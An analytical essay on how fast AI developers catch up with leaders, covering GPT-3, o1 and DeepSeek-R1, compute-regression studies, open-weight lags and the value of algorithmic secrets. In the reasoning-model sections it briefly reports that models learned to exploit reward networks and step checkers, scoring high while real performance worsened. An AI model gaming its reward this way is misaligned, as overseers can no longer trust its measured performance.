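Cottier estimates that if nobody had published the scaling laws or GPT-3, another developer would have discovered one or the other about six months later, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. The estimate starts from how early GPT-3 arrived. Extrapolating the average trend in training compute implied that a model of its size would arrive 25 months later. Allowing for models well ahead of the average reduced the gap to 2 months, and one researcher's remark suggested 12. A weighted average gives 11 months, which Cottier cut to six after considering what the experts had said. Because the inputs range from 2 to 25 months, the six-month figure is little more than an informed guess.

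Cottier saw little sign that other labs made the discovery independently. Nobody announced a comparable model until the South Korean company Naver did in May 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper. Such projects take only a few months, so the delay suggests that most followers started because of GPT-3. The lack of earlier announcements isn't strong evidence, because DeepMind had Gopher for a year before telling the public. But DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, which was also after the GPT-3 paper.

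A six-month gap would still fit a loose version of the convergence claim. If five equal developers each took an average of two years to find an idea, the second would trail the first by six months on average. In this case, however, the followers did not have to find the idea.

OpenAI and DeepMind also delayed publishing their papers. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have done this partly to keep powerful models from spreading. Cottier thinks the delays slowed other developers significantly but did not estimate by how much. If publishing GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind by six months, not publishing it would have extended OpenAI's lead over its best-equipped rivals by about that much.

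### How reasoning models learn

o1 came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The fullest public account of the method comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they trained two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, from an ordinary language model called DeepSeek-V3-Base.

R1-Zero learned in a loop:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to the same problem, each with its reasoning followed by an answer.
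2. A program checks the answers. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does keeping to the required format.
3. The training procedure compares each solution's reward with the average for that problem, and makes the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step uses

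advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and, ignoring the reward for format, each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

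During training, R1-Zero began to write longer solutions, check its own work and try other approaches, without anyone specifying how it should reason. Its score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The base model still has to be right some of the time. If every problem were equally hard, a model with a 15.6% chance of being right on each attempt would get at least one of 16 attempts right 93% of the time, but a model with a 0.1% chance would do so less than 2% of the time.

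R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added more training stages for R1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes R1's training as alternating between imitating good examples and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used rewards from a neural network that scores answers by human preference only in the last stage, once the model's reasoning was less fragile. Guo and colleagues had found that models can learn to exploit such networks, getting high scores while their real performance gets worse.

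### What OpenAI revealed and what it hid

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1 on 12 September, revealed the most valuable information, that the approach worked. It reported that o1 placed among the top 500 US students on AIME and in the 89th percentile in competitive programming. It also named the general method, large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, and reported that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. In a talk with the same title three weeks later, three OpenAI researchers described how o1 breaks problems into smaller steps and corrects its errors.

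OpenAI did not disclose o1's learning algorithm, rewards, training problems, base model or compute. It also hid most of o1's reasoning. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* points out that users still paid for the hidden "reasoning tokens". OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding them. A rival with the full reasoning could have trained its own model to imitate it.

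Rivals therefore knew the general direction but not the exact method. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek tried two approaches that failed. The first was to reward each step of the reasoning rather than only the final answer. Steps are hard to define and to check, and the model learned to exploit the system that checked them. The second was tree search, as in AlphaGo. A text can continue in far more ways than a Go game, and DeepSeek could not train a model to estimate reliably how promising a partial solution was. OpenAI had published work on rewarding individual steps in 2023, so its papers may have pointed rivals in a less useful direction than its announcement did.

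### How fast the followers came

These are some of the first reasoning models that other companies released:

| Model | Company | Release | Time after o1's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 10 weeks |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 11 weeks |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 14 weeks |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4 months |
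| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 5 months |

The early previews were weaker than o1, but R1 performed about as well, solving 79.8% of the AIME problems compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December. Moonshot reported 77.5% for Kimi k1.5. The two Chinese companies published on the same day and had settled on similarly simple methods, without tree search or rewards for individual steps.

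The true lags were longer than the table suggests, because OpenAI must have had o1 working for some time before announcing it. But release dates can also make a rival look slower than it was. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of the announcement, nearly five months before Anthropic released a reasoning model.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its "speculative guesstimate" for o1 is ten times that, assuming that o1 started from GPT-4o and that reinforcement learning added little compute. If rivals had to wait for their compute to catch up with the leader's, a tenfold gap would delay them by 17 to 20 months at recent growth rates, or 10 to 11 months if everyone shared better methods. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1. One likely reason for the shorter delay is that o1 used far more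 compute than the idea required, so DeepSeek did not have to match it.

Nearly all of R1's compute went into its base model, V3. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours in all, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is about 5% of the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3. The R1 figures leave out failed attempts and the trial runs on a smaller model that gave DeepSeek the confidence to go ahead.

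### What happened with smaller base models

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. In the expanded version of their paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, Guo and colleagues report that neither model improved meaningfully on AIME. As their solutions got longer, the models began to repeat themselves and could not use the extra length to reason better. The method worked once the team moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. The team advises others to test it on sufficiently large models.

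The same paper contains a counterexample to this apparent size threshold. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model that specialises in mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. Alibaba's own tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. So 7 billion parameters were enough for reinforcement learning to work if the model had already learned a lot of mathematics. That fits the finding of Du and colleagues that some abilities depend on how well a model predicts text rather than on its size.

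Developers also did not need to train their own large model to reach the threshold. Alibaba had put Qwen2.5-32B online for anyone to download. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it, and the resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, close to the 50.0% of Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6%, but that method depended on R1 already existing.

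### Amodei on why several companies managed it at once

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explained the rush in a January 2025 essay, reproduced in the link post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*. He wrote that companies had spent years scaling up pretraining, but reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and everyone was still spending very little on it. Raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million could bring huge gains, so any company with a strong pretrained model could produce a good reasoning model. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to end soon, as the leaders increased their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and more.

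DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 fits this account well. It also helps explain the difference from GPT-3, because a follower in 2024 could add a cheap stage to a model it already had instead of having to pay for a new training run of record size, as in 2020.

Amodei had a stake in the argument, because his essay defends American restrictions on selling chips to China, and the case for them is stronger if DeepSeek's success was a brief exception. The prediction has not clearly come true, since Epoch AI still saw a roughly constant lag for open models in April 2026. Amodei considered R1 less interesting than V3. One reader of the link post objected that R1-Zero was the important result, because it learned to reason without human examples, and asked whether the big labs had already known this would work.

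### Did they converge, or did they react?

We can't tell from R1's release date whether DeepSeek was already working on the idea before the September 2024 announcement. The main training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took 278 hours together, less than 12 days, so DeepSeek had plenty of time to start after the announcement and still release R1 four months later.

There are some signs that DeepSeek started earlier. It had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, in a paper on a small mathematics model. Guo and colleagues also write that they experimented on Qwen2-Math-7B "prior to the launch" of o1. If that phrase refers to the experiments, DeepSeek had the essential result before OpenAI announced anything. But they say they wanted a base model that had not been trained on a reasoning model's output, so the phrase may only mean that Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B before o1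 came out. Even an experiment in August 2024 might have been a reaction to rumours, since Reuters had reported in July that OpenAI was working on a secret reasoning project.

Rivals most likely followed OpenAI at around the same time because they already had good enough base models and all heard the same news. By late 2024 several companies had base models good enough for the method to work, and some were already experimenting with reinforcement learning. They then learned from OpenAI's announcement which experiments to focus on. The news would have been of little use to them without suitable base models, but they would probably have arrived further apart if they had not heard it.

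### A small team copies AlphaFold 2

In biology, the leader kept more of its method to itself for longer. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, by a wide margin in late 2020. A small academic team published a similar program, RoseTTAFold, about seven months later, on 15 July 2021. According to Epoch AI, the team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design, including its use of attention, but not the exact architecture or the training methods. DeepMind published those details on the same day that the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

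On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely the predicted shape matches the real one, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold's training used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10²¹. That comparison is shaky because Epoch AI seems to have assumed that the chips did not use their fast matrix units. If they did, the same calculation gives nearly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about twice AlphaFold 2's. Either way, both programs were trained with no more than about a fiftieth of GPT-3's compute, so the details that DeepMind had not yet published are more likely to explain the difference in accuracy than a shortage of chips.

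## How much of the difference between developers does compute explain?

One pair of programs, such as AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold, can't show how much compute matters in general. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT, statistically analyzes 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. That figure mostly reflects how the best models improved over time and is a poor guide to which developer leads at a given date.

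### The regression

Each model has a score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam test MMLU, adjusted so that pure guessing earns zero. No score can exceed 100%, which makes it awkward to fit with a straight line, so Mertens and colleagues convert each score y into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50% becomes 0, and 90% becomes 2.2. They then fit

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

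- C is training compute, and β is the gain in log-odds from ten times more of it. The estimate of β is 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%.
- The period term is what everyone gained at the same compute as time passed, or shared progress. There are three periods of nine to twelve months.
- The developer term, or developer effect, is how far a company's models do better or worse than their compute and date predict. Ten major companies each have their own, and the rest fall into three groups by size.
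- The residual is whatever remains for the individual model.

An effect of 0.69 in log-odds means little by itself, so Mertens and colleagues ask how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ β)

The effect for the last period is 0.692, which gives 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789), or 7.5. Matching a model of late 2024 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023. But the effect for the middle period is just as large, so the regression implies no shared progress between early 2024 and the following winter. That is hard to believe because, by other estimates, the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year.

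### What the shares mean

Mertens and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the explained variation in scores between compute and developers. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation, developers alone explain 25%, and both together explain 50%. The two overlap because some developers use far more compute than others. Compute adds 40 percentage points if it enters the equation first and 25 if it enters second, so its share is the average, 32.5%. The developers' share, calculated the same way, is 17.5%.

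By this method, compute explains 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Developer effects explain 14% to 34% depending on the sample, and shared progress explains 3% to 10%. Between 32% and 47% remains unexplained.

The 32% figure depends on which models are in the sample. In this sample, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times more than those at the 5th. If every developer had used the same amount, compute would explain none of the variation, though it would matter just as much to each model. So the 32% doesn't apply to a race between a few companies with similar budgets.

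Many of the 809 models are also not independent of each other. Most came from a public leaderboard that includes many adapted versions of other developers' models, and 770 of the leaderboard's entries were built from only 211 base models. When a small developer adapted Meta's Llama, the compute Meta used is generally counted as that developer's.

Mertens and colleagues call developer effects "secret sauce", but the term covers advantages that need not be secret, including better datasets, good engineering and the use of a stronger model as a teacher. A rival may fully understand a method and still lack the data or staff to use it. The study also treats each developer's effect as fixed for the whole two and a half years, so anything a company learned halfway through ends up partly in the residual.

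Nvidia has the largest developer effect, equivalent to a compute factor of 61, and Microsoft is close behind. These factors compare each company with the group of small developers, not with its main rivals. DeepSeek has the lowest factor of the ten, 2.3, so the largest ratio between two major companies is about 27. The estimates for the companies usually at the frontier are very imprecise. OpenAI's factor is about 10, but given the standard error, it could be anywhere from 0.2 to more than 500.

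The developer effects also change with the sample. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, Nvidia, which appears to be the baseline, comes last, and Meta, the next lowest, comes out about 20,000 times more efficient. A company's methods can't be both the best in the industry and thousands of times worse than its rivals', so a few unusual models must be driving the result. Nvidia's small Minitron models, for example, were cut down from a bigger model and trained on its outputs, but the bigger model's compute does not count toward theirs.

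Models from the same developer also differ in efficiency. After allowing for compute and date, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times more out of its compute than one at the 10th. If a company had a recipe that reliably beat everyone else's, its own models should vary less than that.

### Where the 80–90% comes from

For their headline result, Mertens and colleagues took the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They added up the terms of the equation for each model and found that compute contributed 77% of the total for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the institute where Mertens and Thompson work, describes this result as scale alone explaining 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

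The share of a model's score attributed to compute depends on the baseline. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the baseline is about 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 2. With a baseline of 10²² FLOP, compute's share falls to 52% for Llama 2 and 81% for GPT-4.5. Compute explains less of the difference between models as the amounts of compute used to train them get closer, and rival frontier models are much closer to each other in compute than to a model trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP.

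Comparing the two models directly avoids the problem. From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. In the equation, compute adds 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while 1.3 is subtracted because GPT-4.5 did worse than predicted for its size. By these figures, compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose.

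But the calculation assumes that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI has never published the number, and this figure comes from LifeArchitect.AI, a website whose estimates Mertens and colleagues call very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a tenth as much.

The hardware estimates support the lower figure. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of top speed, that is 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 100,000 chips running at top speed for 165 days would reach only about a third of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI researcher estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips and would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would have needed more chips than OpenAI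 had.

The study's main robustness check has a similar problem. Without the LifeArchitect.AI figures, the best model of the last period is DeepSeek-V3, which Mertens and colleagues put at 10^25.8 FLOP. That figure seems to count all 671 billion of V3's parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones, which makes it about 18 times too high. (The same slip would make DeepSeek look less efficient than it was.)

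Keeping the published β of 0.789, compute's share of the improvement since Llama 2 depends heavily on which figure one uses:

| Later model | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase since Llama 2 | Compute's share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, figure in the study | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5,000-fold | 115% |
| GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's figure | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 470-fold | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3, figure in the study | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 79-fold | 81% |
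| DeepSeek-V3, active parameters only | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4-fold | 26% |

These estimates are rough, because correcting the data would also change β somewhat. Epoch AI has also published a much lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵, which would make the share 59%. But it inferred that from the model's test scores, so using it to explain test scores would be circular.

For GPT-4.5, the headline claim still roughly holds after a tenfold correction. But DeepSeek-V3 got most of the way to GPT-4.5's performance with only four times Llama 2's compute. In early 2025, compute was the main way to reach the best performance, but a developer could come close by other means.

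### Does compute matter less among large models?

The coefficient β is 1.10 for the smaller half of the major developers' models and 0.47 for the larger half. If the leader scores 70%, a rival with a tenth of the compute would score 51% with a β of 0.79 and 59% with a β of 0.47. Using Epoch AI's figure, the lower coefficient would also reduce compute's share of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 to about half.

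It isn't clear that compute has a smaller effect among the largest models. The compute of large closed models is the least well known, and random errors in measuring it pull its coefficient towards zero. Either way, the data give no good reason to use the higher estimate when comparing large models.

The choice of test probably makes compute look more important. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models and six tests to estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. On MMLU-Pro, which rewards knowledge, models that had only been pretrained were already close to that score. In mathematics and following instructions they were well below it, so later training made much more difference. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on hard mathematics problems,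 shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the spread in efficiency between individual models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Compute was still the largest factor for the best models, at 73–75%.

Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute such models use while answering. When these models were included, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. The omission matters more now than in March 2025, when the data end, because nearly all leading models since then have been reasoning models.

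Zhang and colleagues fitted a ceiling to the scores that one group of models reached at each level of compute, then checked it against the next group. On four of the six tests, including MMLU-Pro, the share of new models above the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 2%. The ceiling for mathematics kept rising. Models with the same compute fell short of the ceiling by very different amounts. Compute seems to limit what a good developer can achieve with the methods available at the time, and many developers achieve less. However, the researchers checked whether the ceiling was stable only about three months ahead, and mostly on models anyone can download.

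### Rivals at the same date

The question for the lead claim is whether, among models from the same few weeks, the one with the most compute is best. Epoch AI has a table that pairs estimates of training compute with scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Two groups of models from 2025 make the comparison:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
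|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.9 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

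In both groups, compute differs about a hundredfold and the model with the most compute is not the best. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and each score has a margin of error of several points. Unlike R1, GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. But an updated DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025, which was not one either, scored 137.2 with less than a hundredth of GPT-4.5's compute.

So the compute used in the final training run was a bad predictor of how developers ranked in 2025. That year may have been unusual, because a company could use cheap reinforcement learning to overtake rivals that had spent their money on pretraining. Epoch AI gives this explanation for why OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and expects the company to return to larger runs.

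The compute used in a single training run also doesn't measure a developer's total access to compute. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as the final training run for its flagship model shrank. If that money bought better experiments, compute contributed to GPT-5's lead in a way that training FLOP doesn't measure.

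### A tenfold gap and a lag of a few months

Total spending on compute is therefore a fairer test. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. OpenAI outspent them by even more. At recent growth rates, a tenfold gap should put a rival 17 to 20 months behind, or 10 to 11 months if everyone shares better methods.

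The measured lags are much shorter. Most of them compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found when a publicly sold closed model had first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

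Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete. Lags in cybersecurity are longer. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity index in October 2026, was level with closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models.

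The last column here turns the prediction around. It gives the compute gap that would produce each lag if compute grows 5-fold a year and shared methods improve 3-fold:

| What the tests measure | Lag (months) | Compute gap that predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 3 | 2-fold |
| General ability, early 2026 | 4 | 2.5-fold |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 | 2.7-fold |
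| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 | 4- to 5-fold |

Followers with perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute perform as if they had between a fifth and a half. GLM-5.3 matches the spending figures most closely, because Zhipu alone has less than the combined total, but even its lag is well under ten months.

Spending is an imperfect measure because Anthropic uses much of its compute to serve customers, but comparing training runs leads to the same conclusion. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one-eleventh of Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5. It released the model less than six months after GPT-5, with a score two points lower. The formula predicts a lag of 11 months with shared methods and 18 months without them.

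Part of the shortfall is probably not real, because companies test on public benchmarks while they develop a model, which can inflate its scores. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight with questions that outsiders can't see. Open models lagged by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. A lag of eight to ten months corresponds to a 6- to 10-fold compute gap, which is close to what the spending figures suggest. The comparison uses only about 110 data points and is far from conclusive, but it is the best reason to doubt that followers have closed so much of the gap.

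Release dates also make the lag look shorter than it is. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. Headlines about a new release therefore report the follower's lag when it is shortest. The open-weight leader is also the best of many followers at the time, so its lag is shorter than a typical follower's.

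These corrections could plausibly double a three-month lag, but it would still be far shorter than the 17 to 20 months a follower would wait if it got no benefit from improving methods. Followers must therefore be gaining knowledge quickly, either from others or through their own work. Epoch AI guesses that copying methods and training on the leaders' outputs make a tenfold gap several times smaller but don't close it, which agrees well with the table. The gap in compute still predicts who is behind, since the best open-weight models have stayed behind the best closed ones throughout, but it overstates how far behind they are.

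### Have export controls widened the gap?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese companies can't yet make enough good ones at home. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the gap in training compute between the two countries had grown somewhat, and that the American data centres under construction could widen it further. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, had said the gap in AI might be widening. But Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, and some get smuggled ones.

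On the same assumptions as before, each doubling of the compute gap should add about three months to the lag. No such increase has appeared so far. Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Raschka, using a different index, gives three months for December 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, before it fell to four to seven months.

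Either the controls have not yet doubled the gap in compute, or Chinese companies have made up for the larger gap in other ways. Nobody publishes compute totals for Moonshot or DeepSeek that would show which is true. The controls could also take time to affect the lag, because a company that can't buy new chips this year can still use the chips it had last year.

American open-weight models are a useful comparison because export controls don't affect them. The best on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier. It was 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips, so if access to compute determined the order, it would be ahead of Moonshot. However, Amazon may not have tried to build the strongest model it could.

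### Developers with plenty of compute and no lead

Google trailed OpenAI in 2023 despite using more compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵, yet Google announced it almost nine months after GPT-4. Google eventually got ahead in March 2025, when its Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 145.1 on Epoch AI's index, against 142.8 for o1, then the best model OpenAI had on sale. The lead lasted about three weeks, until OpenAI released o3, which it had announced the previous December.

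xAI, Elon Musk's company, started in 2023 and built one of the largest chip clusters in the world. Grok 3 used about ten times the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out the same month and scored higher. Grok 4 edged past o3 in July 2025 by a fifth of a point, far less than the margin of error, and GPT-5 beat it four weeks later with an eighth of the compute. Epoch AI considers both Grok models inefficient for their size. Still, xAI went from nothing to roughly level with the frontier in about two years, which would have been impossible without a great many chips.

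Meta's position changed the most. Its Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was only 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was almost seven months behind OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. Maverick used about a seventeenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta was still training a much bigger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, and later reportedly discussed abandoning it. Meta had the chips to train a larger model but did not produce one it was willing to release.

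A year later, Meta was back near the front. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored 155.1, a level Anthropic and OpenAI had reached two months earlier. Meta had hired heavily for a new laboratory in the meantime, but it had also kept buying chips, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the new staff. However, Meta already had more than enough compute for a good model in 2025, when it was seven months behind.

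## What does secrecy add to a lead?

Meta had plenty of chips in 2025 and still fell seven months behind, so it must have lacked something its rivals had. Part of that may have been knowledge they kept to themselves. Developers can keep four kinds of knowledge secret, and rivals learn each in a different way:

| What is secret | Example from o1 | How rivals learn it |
|---|---|---|
| That a result is possible | A language model can match top students in a mathematics competition | The announcement |
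| The general method | Reinforcement learning on the model's reasoning | The announcement, or using the product |
| The exact recipe | Rewards, training problems and settings | Leaks, new staff, published papers or their own experiments |
| The skill of making it work | Which approaches fail and how to rescue a training run | Hiring people who have done it, or practice |

When a developer announces a result, it reveals that the result is possible, but it can keep the method secret. Releasing a product reveals more than an announcement does. Anyone who watched o1 pause before answering could guess that it was working through the problem first. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily spot and copy. A small training trick, by contrast,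 may leave no visible trace. Even though a product shows little of how it was made, a rival can train its own model on the product's answers.

The value of an insight has little to do with how hard it is to steal. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is awkward to steal, but someone could explain the attention mechanism, on which all transformers depend, in a phone call. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who directs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said that an algorithmic secret may be a single sentence, and that such secrets often move between companies in the heads of researchers who change jobs.

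Skill probably spreads most slowly, because much of it is knowing what not to try. DeepSeek spent time on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and on tree search before giving up on both. A single new employee who had seen those methods fail elsewhere could have saved it that time.

### How many months is a secret worth?

Secrets and chips can go on the same scale. If a method cuts the compute needed for a result k-fold, its owner can get the result now instead of waiting for its compute to grow k-fold. With compute growing G-fold a year,

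value of the secret = ln k / ln G years

| Saving in compute | Value at 4.1-fold growth | Value at 5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3 months | 3 months |
| 3-fold | 9 months | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 20 months | 17 months |
| 100-fold | 39 months | 34 months |

Most secrets are probably near the top of this table. When Gundlach and colleagues tested single changes to a small transformer, most gave less than a twofold gain, worth under six months. Several secrets together are worth less than the sum of their separate values. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes between an LSTM and a modern transformer gives 21.7-fold, or 26 months, but the measured combined gain in small models was 7.9-fold, or 18 months.

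A secret is worth even less if other methods keep improving and everyone gets the improvements. If those improvements cut the compute needed threefold each year, a secret method that also cuts it threefold gives a lead of about five months instead of nine.

All these figures are upper limits, because a rival may learn the method before its compute has grown enough to do without it. If a rival with the same compute takes six months to learn the method and put it to use, its delay is six months whether the method cuts the compute needed by a factor of three or a hundred. The delay from a large secret therefore depends more on how long the method stays secret than on how much compute it saves.

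Secrecy matters most between developers with equal compute. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute has to wait 20 months for enough chips even if it knows the method from the start. If it learns the method at any point during those 20 months, the secrecy has cost it nothing. The last three columns here show how many months a threefold secret adds to the lead, depending on when the rival can start to use the method (with compute growing 4.1-fold a year):

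| Rival's compute | Wait for compute (months) | Usable after 6 months | Usable after 12 months | Usable after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the leader's | 0 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Half | 6 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| A tenth | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

When two developers are otherwise equal, even a small secret puts its holder ahead. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would need a secret worth more than a tenfold increase in compute to overtake it.

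A thief with few chips gains even less if the stolen method works better at larger scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew roughly as C^0.28, where C is compute. If a secret method with the same exponent cuts the compute the leader needs tenfold, it cuts it about fivefold for a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute, and less than threefold for one with a hundredth. The thief might not recognise the method's value, because a method that helps only large models would look worthless in small tests.

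Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise write that a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. They add that a thief without these could pass the recipe to someone who has them.

### Can rivals find the method themselves?

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI considered three ways a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. All three also limit how long a secret stays valuable.

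Companies with little compute have a strong reason to invent efficient methods. DeepSeek, for example, developed a more efficient form of attention and the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1. A small company may also take more risks, because a failed training run costs it less. But the leaders can run more experiments, gain more from methods that work better at larger scale, and pay researchers more. Epoch AI therefore thinks companies with more compute are more likely to innovate faster.

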